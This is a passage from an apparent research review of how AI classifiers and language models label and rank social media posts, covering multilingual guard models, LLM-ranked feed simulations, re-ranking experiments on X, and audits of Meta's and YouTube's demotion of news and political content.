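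Many people mix languages within a sentence (code-switching) or write one language in the script of another. Training data for either language alone may contain few examples of such writing. Zhao and colleagues reported that Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.77 on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, but 0.56 on a test built around code-switching. PolyGuard did about equally well on both, so a guard model can handle mixed language.

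Simpler tools, such as keyword lists, can fail completely when the text is in a different script. The Hindi entries in Sabadin and colleagues' list were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, but the test sentences used Latin letters. The list matched nothing, so its false-positive rate was zero and it missed all of the hate speech.

Rarer languages are also harder for language models because of how the models split text into tokens. These pieces come from a fixed vocabulary that favours the letter sequences most common in the text used to build it. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a rarer language may be split into many short fragments that mean little by themselves. The model must then learn what each combination means from few examples, and a slur may share most of its fragments with a harmless word. Informal spelling makes this worse, since one romanised Hindi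 word may be split in several ways. The benchmarks described here don't separate the effect of word-splitting from that of the shortage of data.

### Repairs made with local knowledge

A larger model isn't always necessary. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier for Singapore that covers English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. They trained it on local data, using numerical representations of text from an existing OpenAI model as input. It did better than several commercial and freely available systems across 17 benchmarks, and the Singapore government uses it. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3 on culturally specific examples in ten Indian languages. The model raised no false alarms on XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. Both teams had the money and data to train a classifier, which many small communities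 lack.

A community can also write down what it knows for an existing model to use. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, tried this with Hindus and Chakmas, the largest religious and Indigenous minorities in Bangladesh. Eleven members of each community collected 132 posts that they found insensitive, most of which the majority tended to see as harmless, and explained why. When a user enters a text, Mod-Guide searches this collection for similar passages and gives them to GPT-4 along with the user's query. The model explains how the text might hurt people and suggests a rewording. Users can choose the tone of the reply, from a teacher's to a judge's.

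Das and colleagues showed an expert from each community ten posts, with GPT-4's responses to each. The Hindu expert found that GPT-4 alone was mostly correct but shallow, and that the community's material often added depth. For the Chakma expert, this material changed the verdict on a post that said people who wanted the army out of the hills didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 alone found nothing hurtful in the post, while Mod-Guide called it dismissive, and the expert thought Mod-Guide's response was more accurate. Neither version flagged a crude sexual insult against Indigenous women in another post, although the response did criticize the post's use of the word *upojati*.

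In another test with 15 people, Indigenous and Bengali participants tended to prefer different tones, while religion made no detectable difference. Das and colleagues also showed that the added material changed GPT-4's wording by more than chance would explain, though this doesn't establish that the wording improved.

These results show that the approach can work, but not how often, because Das and colleagues report no error rates. The questions they put to Mod-Guide came from the same 132 posts that it could search, so it may often have found the community's explanation of the post it was judging. A fairer test would use new posts and include acceptable ones, because a collection of only insensitive speech can't be used to measure how many harmless posts the system would flag.

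False positives would matter more if a platform used Mod-Guide for enforcement. The remark about the army was condescending, but it was also an opinion about whether troops should stay in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most of the country's Indigenous people live. Mod-Guide only advises the author to say it more respectfully. A platform that used the same verdict as a risk label and demoted the post would limit the reach of one side in a political dispute.

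## Ranking experiments: what happens when a model's judgement orders a feed

A label limits a post's reach only when a feed uses it to rank other posts above it, and the classifier tests described so far don't test that step. Researchers have studied ranked feeds in three ways. In a simulation, they give a language model a batch of posts and ask it to choose among them. In a re-ranking experiment, they change the order of the feeds that volunteers see on a real platform. In an amplification study, they compare a platform's feed with a plain list of recent posts.

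### Letting a language model choose the posts

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues simulated feeds in *Polarization by Default* (2026) with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received 100 randomly chosen posts and listed the ten it ranked highest. It received only the first 200 characters of each post's text, without the author's name or like count.

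Pagan and colleagues gave the models six different instructions. The neutral one said only "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, attract likes and comments, inform people, or provoke debate. With three providers and three platforms, this made 54 combinations, each run 100 times. In total, the models picked 54,000 posts from 540,000, though Pagan and colleagues give the larger figure as the number of selections.

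Separate software scored every post for polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1. Under nearly every instruction, the posts the model chose scored higher on average than the pool they came from. The gap was 0.23 with the debate instruction, 0.21 with the neutral one, 0.16 with the engagement instruction and 0.15 with the information instruction. The model therefore favoured polarising posts more when it had no guidance than when it was asked for engaging posts. Pagan and colleagues conclude that a model's default behaviour is a form of editorial choice.

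The models' preferences are less certain because the same software supplied both the polarisation scores and the topic labels, and the two are closely correlated.

| Platform | Average polarisation score | Posts about news and social concerns |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 44.6% |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 77.5% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82.3% |

The score may therefore partly measure whether a post is about public affairs. Pagan and colleagues also found that the models picked too many posts about news and too few about daily life. Such a feed might suit a newspaper. The models' apparent bias toward conflict may partly reflect a bias toward news.

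The results for toxic posts depended much more on the instruction. The pool's average toxicity was about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much the average for the chosen posts differed from it.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaging | +0.138 | +0.120 | +0.028 |
| Most informative | −0.103 | −0.101 | −0.055 |

Claude chose posts that were about twice as toxic as the pool when prompted to select for engagement, and about a fifth as toxic as the pool when prompted to select for information. A platform could move an angry post about an election from the top of the feed to the bottom by changing one sentence of its prompt, without changing its model or its rules.

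The political results cover only X, where authors' profiles gave some indication of their views. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the posts in the pool and left-leaning authors 17.9%. On average, the left-leaning share of the chosen posts was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the pool, and the right-leaning share was 4.2 points lower. Right-leaning authors would still have about 39% of the places and left-leaning authors about 27%, so these averages don't support Pagan and colleagues' claim that the political make-up of the pool is inverted.

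The left-leaning gain also depended on the instruction. It was largest, at about 17 points, when the models looked for posts that would provoke debate, and almost disappeared when they looked for posts that would go viral.

### Bias without knowing the author

The models saw no author names, but they could still favour left-leaning authors by preferring certain subjects. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning authors each write 200 posts, and 120 of the posts from the left and 60 from the right are about public policy. A model that picks 15% of policy posts and 5% of all others will choose 22 posts from the left and 16 from the right, although it applies the same rates to both.

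Pagan and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. They trained a program to predict which posts the models would choose, and the author's inferred politics added almost nothing to predictions based on features such as topic, polarisation and toxicity. The models may also have responded to the opinions in the posts, since the text of a political post often shows which side its author is on. In either case, a platform could not remove the bias by hiding the author's name and profile from the model. Similarly, a risk classifier that has no information about which outlet published a story can still demote one outlet more than another if the first covers more crime or quotes more threats.

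The effects are small by the usual statistical measure. Political leaning explained 1.3% of the variation in which posts the models chose, and polarisation explained 5.5%. Effects this small can still noticeably change exposure. Left-leaning authors got about 50% more places than their share of the pool would have given them, or roughly one extra post in every ten-post feed.

The authors' politics are also uncertain, because two small language models inferred them from profiles and posts and left 36.6% of the pool unclassified. These unclassified authors lost 5.0 points, more than the right-leaning authors did, so part of the left's gain may come from a preference for people who write openly about politics. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already cheap models when Pagan and colleagues tested them around the end of 2025, and newer models may choose differently.

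The simulated feeds were the same for every reader and ignored likes, replies and shares, whereas X's Phoenix model ranks posts by predicting what each reader will do. The simulation is closer to Attie, a Bluesky tool that uses Claude to build a feed from a user's written description, although that description would still shape the result.

### Re-ordering the feeds of real users

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, by Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), tested ranking on people rather than in a simulation. Some participants saw a test feed in which some political posts had been moved down based on GPT-4's labels. Afterwards, they were less hostile to the other party than participants who saw a feed ranked by engagement, with average hostility scores of 69.3 and 74.8 respectively. Demotion based on human labels had almost the same effect.

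In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the method to real feeds on X. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features got the label.

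The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, some participants had labelled posts moved far down their feeds, while others had labelled posts added to theirs. Control groups kept X's order.

| | Labelled posts demoted | Labelled posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
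| Change in labelled posts seen, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of change in hostility between American parties. The likely range for the demotion group is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. They measured the effect a day after the experiment ended and don't know how long it lasted. Demotion also led people to report less anger and sadness while scrolling. It had no detectable effect on how much they used X or how often they liked and reposted.

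Before the intervention, the label applied to about a third of the political posts that participants saw and roughly one in ten of all the posts they saw. Yet 74.2% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect from the extension.

The experiment was designed to help readers get along, and by that measure it worked, but the method would work equally well for other aims. Piccardi and colleagues used the same label to reduce hostility in one group and increase it in the other by changing what happened to labelled posts. A platform could just as easily replace the eight features with "criticism of the police" or "doubts about the election result". That could make a subject nearly disappear from people's feeds, and most users might never notice.

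Even with the original definition, the label could catch a news report that quotes a politician's call for violence, as the threat label caught the council report. The experiment measured the effect on readers and was too small to change any author's audience much.

### A longer test on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five ranking systems for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two systems used Perspective API to promote posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged to challenge stereotypes or to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. The fifth added stories from 95 news outlets, which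 made up as much as 15% of a person's feed.

Together, the five systems reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Adding news had the largest estimated effect (0.044 standard deviations), followed by promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042). Promoting constructive posts without demoting anything had no significant effect, but its result wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of the version with demotion, so the experiment doesn't show that adding demotion increased the effect.

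With the changes, people also reported slightly worse experiences overall, and the effect was strongest among those who received extra news. They did not become better informed about current events by the researchers' measure. Stafford notes in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, although the paper's title promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32.

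The five systems also show that a well-meant ranking rule can act as a gatekeeper. The list of 95 outlets helps the newspapers on it but not a local paper that the selectors left out. The system based on appeal across party lines replaced other civic posts, and it could easily reject an accurate report that one party finds unwelcome. Stray and colleagues expect that journalists and politicians would adapt their posts to such a system if a platform adopted it for everyone, but they could not measure this because only their volunteers saw the altered feeds.

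### X's own feed compared with a time-ordered one

Amplification studies examine what a platform already does. The earliest large one, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021), came from inside Twitter and used a long-running experiment that kept nearly two million active accounts on a time-ordered feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning news sources.

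Outsiders can't assign accounts in this way without a platform's help, so later researchers recruited users or simulated them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the top ten posts from both kinds of feed for 806 people and asked them about each post. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to use one feed or the other for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used language models instead of people to operate 1,120 accounts, each with an invented personality that determined what it liked and followed.

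Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whose values X’s feed promotes. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the feeds of 715 people, then compared the posts that X promoted with everything posted by the accounts those people followed.

| Study | Version of the feed | What the algorithm promoted |
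|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter before Elon Musk bought it | The mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries |
| Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | Anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side |
| Gauthier and colleagues | July to September 2023 | Conservative posts (+20%) more than liberal posts (+3%) |
| Epstein and colleagues | September and October 2024 | Posts about rules, security and tradition over posts about caring |
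| Morosini and colleagues | November 2024 | Right-leaning posts (+23%) and toxic posts (+39%), with no clear change for left-leaning posts |

Milli and colleagues measured how partisan posts were, regardless of side, and Epstein and colleagues measured values instead of party leaning. Three other teams, those of Huszár, Gauthier and Morosini, compared left with right, and all three found that the feed tended to favour the right, both before and after Twitter's change of owner. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that, for far-left participants, Twitter amplified the far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, so which side the feed favours can depend on who is reading.

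The lean is also the opposite of the one Pagan and colleagues found in language models. The two results are compatible, because X's algorithm learned from users' behaviour, while the simulated feeds reflected the models' own choices. A platform that replaced an engagement-based feed with a language model's selection might exchange one political bias for another. An overall comparison between parties wouldn't show whether the new system treated each post fairly, since two biases can partly cancel out.

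Engagement is a plausible cause of the older bias. Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing other values, especially for Democrats. They suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that X counts the replies as a sign of interest. The evidence is thin, because replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in their data, which would be about 65 replies. The cause may also have weakened. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights X published in August 2026 reduced the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

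### What happened to posts by news organisations

Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in the time-ordered and algorithmic feeds of users who agreed to it. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the time-ordered feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, a reduction of 58.1% after adjusting for differences between users. The share fell by more than half for both liberal outlets (from 8.5% to 3.7%) and conservative ones (from 3.2% to 1.3%). Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

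Much of this may be due to how often news outlets post, rather than to a penalty on journalism. An early version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2023) also found that news outlets were the accounts Twitter's algorithm reduced most, and attributed this mainly to their posting frequency. Suppose a reader follows a newspaper that posts 30 times a day and 30 friends who each post once. The newspaper supplies half of the time-ordered feed. If the ranking system shows at most five posts from any account, the newspaper's share falls to 5 in 35, or 14%, even though the ranking doesn't depend on whether a post is news.

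News posts may also attract fewer likes and replies than posts about entertainment or activism. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the time-ordered feed. X could also have penalised posts with links to other sites, or attached risk labels to some of them. The newspaper loses readers in every case, but each cause has a different remedy. An editor could respond to a limit on frequent posting by posting less often, while a wrong risk label would need an appeal.

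Gauthier and colleagues' results also suggest that a loss of reach can continue after its cause is removed. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end of the experiment. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, perhaps because they still followed the accounts it had shown them. If so, a newspaper that a feed hides for a few months may gain fewer followers, and lifting the restriction wouldn't make up the difference.

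### Why these studies can't measure a risk label

Switching from time order to X's For You feed adds posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, ranks posts by predicted engagement and applies filters. Morosini and colleagues point out that their comparison measures the combined effect of these changes, not the effect of ranking alone. Epstein and colleagues come closer to isolating ranking because they looked only at posts from accounts people followed, but their result still combines the effects of ranking by predicted engagement and any labels that X applied.

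The amplification studies in the table are also limited by their timing. All of them tested feeds from 2024 or earlier, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, date the integration of Grok into X's moderation and ranking to 2025. The time-ordered feed has also become a less reliable baseline. Pagan and colleagues note that by November 2025, Grok was also ranking the feed of followed accounts.

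X's published code only partly shows how its feed ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer traced the feed in X's 2025 code release back to the parts that produce it and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. One formula in the release reduces the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The published factor is 0.75, but the live system can replace it with another number, so someone reading the code can't tell how much the score drops.

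Re-ranking experiments isolate the effect of a label, but the researchers design that label themselves. A browser extension can only re-rank posts that X has delivered, so it can't restore one that X ranked too low to reach the browser.

Comparing labelled posts with unlabelled ones wouldn't work either, because the two groups differ in other ways. Spam, for example, would attract few readers even without a label. A platform could compare posts that scored just above its threshold with posts just below it, which should be nearly alike. But that would measure the effect only on borderline posts, which may be few if a model's scores bunch near 0 and 1, as Meta's researchers found.

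### An experiment that would measure it

A platform could directly measure how a label affects a post's views by ignoring the label when ranking a random tenth of labelled posts. It would still record the label on those posts. Because they would be chosen at random, any consistent difference in views between them and the other labelled posts would be the effect of the label.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a post belonged to would then check a sample from each against the rules. This step separates the reach that the platform took from real violations from the reach it took by mistake. The results for acceptable posts might look like this, with invented numbers:

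| Acceptable posts labelled by mistake | Average views when demoted | Average views when spared | Reach lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 600 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Other accounts | 240 | 400 | 40% |

If the platform wrongly demoted 1,500 news posts in a month, those posts would have lost about 2.1 million views. Platforms could report both figures by language, dialect or topic. An error rate alone doesn't measure this loss, because two groups with equal error rates may lose very different amounts of reach.

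The experiment would need many posts, because a few popular ones account for most views. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, half of the posts in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes or fewer, although the average was above 13,000. If the standard deviation of views is five times the average, detecting a 20% loss takes roughly 10,000 posts in each group by the usual statistical standards. X could probably collect that many quickly in English. In a language with 500 wrongly labelled posts a month, collecting enough would take more than three years, even if the platform spared half of those posts. A 70% loss could be detected much sooner.

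Some of the spared posts would be harmful, so a platform shouldn't run this experiment on posts labelled as credible threats or child abuse. It could start with labels for spam or borderline material, where mistakenly sparing a post does less damage. Each spared post also displaces another, so sparing too many would distort the comparison. To find out whether a newspaper loses followers when its posts are repeatedly demoted, the platform would have to spare all of an author's labelled posts for several months instead of choosing post by post.

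This would not require new methods. Twitter kept nearly two million accounts on a separate feed for years, and X's code already allows a label to be part of an experiment. A small change to the design would also make it possible to test whether a base model's values affect reach. For example, when Meta replaced Gemini with Muse Spark, it could have had both models label every post and chosen at random which label took effect. Comparing the reach of posts where the models disagreed would have shown whose audience grew or shrank because of the switch.

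## What observers have found on live platforms

Until a platform runs such an experiment and publishes the results, outsiders have to infer the effect of its labels from what they can see. Most of their published findings cover the years up to 2025, when older classifiers and human reviewers did most of the labeling. Language models have since begun to take over that task.

### How outsiders audit a platform

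*Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025), a collection of studies from the University of Amsterdam, describes several ways to study moderation from outside. Researchers can count likes, comments and shares over time, or create test accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. In one such test, researchers using an account with an interest in Viking culture found extremist videos on YouTube only by searching for them. Researchers can also save a list of posts and check later which ones have disappeared or dropped in the search results. Others ask users to share their feeds or account statistics, and occasionally someone leaks internal documents.

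| Method | What it can reveal | How it can miss or misread a demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement over time | Long trends for many outlets | Likes fall when fewer people see a post, and also when readers lose interest |
| Test accounts | What the platform shows a certain kind of user | Invented users may not behave like real ones |
| Donated data | The reach that real posts had | Volunteers are few, and may already suspect a problem |
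| Repeated checks of the same posts | Removals and changes in search rank | Notices rarely give a reason, and feeds can demote posts that search does not |
| Leaked documents | Rules, thresholds and account tags | They are incomplete and soon out of date |

Suppose a newspaper's posts used to get 10,000 views and 200 likes each, and now get 100 likes. The platform may have halved the views, or readers may like half as many of the posts they see. The newspaper can check its own view count, but outsiders usually can't. A fall in views doesn't prove that the platform labelled the posts, because a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement will also show the newspaper less once its readers lose interest. If cooking pages keep their likes while news pages lose theirs, people haven't just stopped using the platform, though they may have tired of news.

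Data has also become harder to get. Many researchers and journalists relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which public posts got the most engagement, until Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which are better evidence of demotion than likes. But researchers generally have to analyse the data on approved servers, and one of the two ways to get access has required a fee since January 2026, according to the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ's assessment, *Threads*. For Threads, Meta's text-based network, the library's search page covers only public profiles with at least 100 followers, which leaves out many ordinary speakers of small languages.

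### How Meta reduced political content

In February 2021, Facebook began tests that showed less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then in the United States. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the tests for the company in *Political Content in Feeds*, saying that people didn't want politics to take over their feeds. By Facebook's estimate, politics made up only about 3% of what Americans saw there. Facebook exempted posts from government agencies and official health bodies, but didn't list news organisations among the exemptions. The tests could therefore have reduced the reach of a newspaper report criticising a ministry's announcement, but not the reach of the announcement itself.

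The method became clearer that August, when Facebook said it was putting less weight on predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment or share a weight of 5. A council report with a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a comment and 2% of a share scores 0.29, ahead of a garden photo that scores 0.22. If Facebook cuts the weights for comments and shares to 1 for political posts only, the report scores 0.09 and drops below the photo. It drops because it is labeled political, even though it hasn't broken any rule and no reviewer has judged it harmful.

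Facebook warned at the time that the change would affect "public affairs content more broadly" and might reduce publishers' traffic. It expanded the tests to more countries in October 2021 and applied the changes worldwide in July 2022. By April 2023, it was also using a post's comments to help decide whether it was political. A notice about a swimming pool's opening hours could presumably be classified as political if commenters argued about the mayor.

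In early 2024, Meta extended the policy to Instagram and Threads. Instagram stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user opted in (Fortune, 2024). Meta's description of political content, quoted by Tech Policy Press, included posts likely to mention "social topics that affect a group of people and/or society at large". That could cover most journalism. More than 200 content creators signed an open letter against the change.

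On January 7, 2025, Meta said it would phase political content back in and show more of it to people who seemed to want it (The Star, *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads*, 2025). In the most recent version of *Our Approach to Political Content*, from September 2025, Meta says it will treat such posts "more like other types of content" and may recommend them to people who don't follow the author. Users can still choose to see less politics. For that setting to work, Meta has to keep classifying posts as political, even though it has dropped the policy that made the label controversial.

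### What happened to news outlets, politicians and activists

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), the largest study of the effect on journalism, compared 40 news organisations with 21 pages that don't publish news, using more than 5.6 million posts. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, and low-quality news sources lost the most. Reactions to the other pages rose over the same period.

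The comparison rules out a general decline in Facebook use, but not a loss of interest in news. The year 2021 began with a riot at the US Capitol and a change of president during a pandemic, so some decline was likely whatever Facebook did. Reactions to news rose again after Meta ended the policy in 2025, which suggests the policy had contributed to the decline. However, the data end on February 13, less than four weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when interest in politics was unusually high.

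*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. After the February 2021 change, the volume of political posts fell by about 0.4% to 0.6%, and their share of all posts didn't change detectably. The two results are partly compatible. According to Facebook's own log, the February change was a test on a small percentage of users, so even a drastic reduction for those people would barely have moved the overall figure. The worldwide change came 17 months later. The studies also measured different things, and a feed can contain almost as many political posts as before but fewer from newspapers.

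Giglietto's *A Pretty Blunt Approach* studies Italian politicians using views, which are better evidence than reactions. It covers 2.5 million Facebook posts from 2021 to 2025 and uses statistical methods to find when trends changed. For re-elected members of parliament, average views per post fell by 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000. The decline began around September 2021, roughly ten months before the worldwide rollout. Facebook announced in October 2021 that it was expanding its tests to more countries, which it did not name and which may have included Italy. Reach recovered only partly after the 2025 reversal.

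Extremist accounts escaped the intended effect by posting much more often. An account whose views per post fall from 53,000 to 15,000 can keep the same total views by posting about three and a half times as often. A small newsroom may not have enough staff to do that.

The main measurement for Instagram comes from Accountable Tech, the advocacy group behind the creators' letter. It obtained statistics from five large accounts that regularly posted about politics. Fortune reports that their average weekly reach per post fell by an estimated 65% over ten weeks. The figures measure reach directly, but the group had already opposed the policy and tracked only five accounts, with no similar non-political accounts for comparison. Meta replied that followers would still see the posts and that the aim was a more positive experience.

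### Search results and borderline posts

In a chapter of the Amsterdam collection, Emillie de Keulenaar tested X's stated policy of demoting posts that are "lawful but awful" instead of removing them. She searched X for Dutch words about immigration each day from September 25 to October 10, 2024, and collected 23,071 posts. She then used OpenAI's moderation tool to score how hateful each post was and compared the scores with the posts' positions in the results and their views. The last column of the table converts her averages into a typical number of views, which a few viral posts can't distort as easily.

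| Hate score | Posts analysed | Average search rank | Average views | Typical views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 5,290 | 49.8 | 14,283 | about 180 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1,330 | 49.2 | 5,849 | about 170 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 824 | 50.5 | 4,248 | about 190 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 693 | 51.4 | 4,921 | about 120 |

De Keulenaar concludes that demotion works as intended, but modestly. Even that seems too strong for search rank. The most hateful posts ranked less than two places below the least hateful ones, and the correlation between hate score and rank was 0.008 (0 means no relationship), which could easily be chance. The most hateful posts did get fewer views, which might reflect demotion in the feed, but the accounts that posted them may also have had fewer followers. X also uses its own classifier, which may label different posts as hateful than OpenAI's does.

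Removals were just as hard to explain. Of 1,392 posts with hate scores above 0.80, 142 had become unavailable by February 2025. The users who wrote them had deleted 20 and restricted access to 5, and X gave no reason for the other 117. The missing posts didn't differ noticeably from those still online, and both groups contained explicit slurs.

The evidence from YouTube is more favourable to journalism. Daniel Jurg, Salvatore Romano and Bernhard Rieder recorded the top 20 search results in Germany, France and the Netherlands around the 2024 European elections. Public broadcasters and established private media dominated, even for a search about voting against immigration. A 2018 study had found that YouTube's own creators outperformed mainstream outlets on controversial subjects. Platforms can evidently promote news as well as demote it, but to promote it they have to decide which outlets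 count as authoritative.

YouTube also puts a notice on videos from broadcasters with public or government funding, but has applied it inconsistently. Jurg and colleagues found no notice on the French channel of Turkey's state broadcaster, though its English, Russian and Arabic channels had one. Two regional Dutch broadcasters also lacked it. YouTube didn't show the notice at all to viewers using the site in several languages, including Danish, Greek, Catalan and Basque. Someone using the site in Danish therefore got less information about a Euronews video than someone using it in Dutch.

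The researchers also returned to 8,142 videos about the election and found that 486 (6%) had become unavailable. They describe these as removals, but in 101 cases the uploader had made the video private, deleted it or closed the account. YouTube cited a breach of its terms for only 4 videos and the termination of the associated account for 202, and it gave no reason for the other 179. Viewers who followed a link to a video from a terminated account saw only a generic message, while the channel's page gave more detail.

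In the chapter on Facebook, Rogers and Kamila Koronska examined "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules without doing so. They counted interactions (reactions, comments and shares) with links about the 2024 US presidential candidates, and classed sites as borderline if a media-rating service had called them extreme or conspiratorial. Mainstream sites received 90% of the 47.2 million interactions, while borderline sites received about 331,000, or 0.7%, a smaller share than in 2016 or 2020.

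Rogers and Koronska think moderation and Facebook's move away from politics probably caused this. But if reactions to news fell as steeply as the study of 40 organisations found, mainstream outlets may have gained a larger share of a much smaller audience. Engagement data can't show whether Facebook demoted the borderline sites or whether their readers moved elsewhere.

### News that platforms hid by mistake

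Some individual cases can show whether a platform has misjudged a particular report, which broad trends can't. In April 2024, Facebook removed posts linking to the *Kansas Reflector*, a non-profit news site, and warned users that the links were a security risk. The site had just published a column criticising Facebook's treatment of a climate documentary. Meta apologised and blamed a security error that it said had nothing to do with the column. Nothing in the public record contradicts that explanation, but outsiders had no way to check it. Because Facebook applied the mistaken label to the whole website, links to years of unrelated reporting disappeared along with links to the column.

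A case closer to the misreading of the council report came in 2018, when YouTube hid a video by *The Atlantic* from its search results. The video showed white nationalists giving Nazi salutes at a meeting in Washington. YouTube treated it as borderline content under its hate-speech policy, although the magazine had filmed the salutes to report on them.

Human reviewers make the same mistake. In 2021, the Oversight Board reviewed the case of an Egyptian user who had shared an Al Jazeera news report about a threat from the armed wing of Hamas. Facebook removed the post after two human reviewers judged that it broke the rule against supporting dangerous organisations, although Al Jazeera's own version stayed up. Facebook restored the post after the Board took up the case, but couldn't explain the reviewers' decision because it didn't require them to record their reasons.

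Anecdotes like these prove that platforms hide legitimate news, but they can't show how often, because the cases that become public usually involve an organisation with a large audience or a user who persists with an appeal.

### Claims of partisan enforcement

American conservatives have accused platforms of hiding their posts since at least 2018, when Vice News found that several Republicans no longer appeared in Twitter's search suggestions. Twitter denied restricting people for their politics, and the same restriction seems to have affected some accounts that weren't political. Internal documents that Elon Musk gave to journalists in December 2022, known as the Twitter Files, showed that staff could tag accounts "Do not amplify" or keep them out of search results and trending topics, and that some conservative accounts had received special treatment. But the documents covered only a selection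 of accounts, so they can't show whether Twitter used these tools more readily against one side.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly endorsed the complaint, saying that Meta's fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. He announced that Meta would replace them in the US with notes written by users. Facebook had demoted posts that the fact-checkers rated false, so their judgements affected reach as well as reputation.

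Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, reviewed eight years of studies for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group preparing a response to a US government inquiry. She found little evidence that platforms restrict conservatives disproportionately because of their views. Several studies showed that right-leaning pages got more engagement than left-leaning ones, but this is weak evidence against such bias, because a platform could have demoted pages that would otherwise have got even more engagement.

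Studies of rule-breaking are more convincing. A study of YouTube found that comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but the difference was no longer significant among videos with similar levels of misinformation, extreme content and negative reactions. A study in *Nature* found that platforms suspended pro-Trump users more often than pro-Biden users, but the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when only Republicans rated the sites for quality.

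An invented example shows how a neutral classifier can produce unequal results. Two groups each write 10,000 posts. In the first group 1,000 posts break the rules, and in the second 500 do. The classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 400 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 90 | 95 |
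| Total flagged | 890 | 495 |

The platform flags almost twice as many posts from the first group, although its error rates are the same for both. A count of suspensions or removals therefore can't establish bias. Bias is still possible when one side breaks the rules more often, because the classifier might also flag a larger share of that side's acceptable posts, say 3%. Testing for this would require checking a sample of acceptable posts from each group. The comparison also assumes that the rules are neutral, and much of the dispute is about whether rules such as a ban on election misinformation are.

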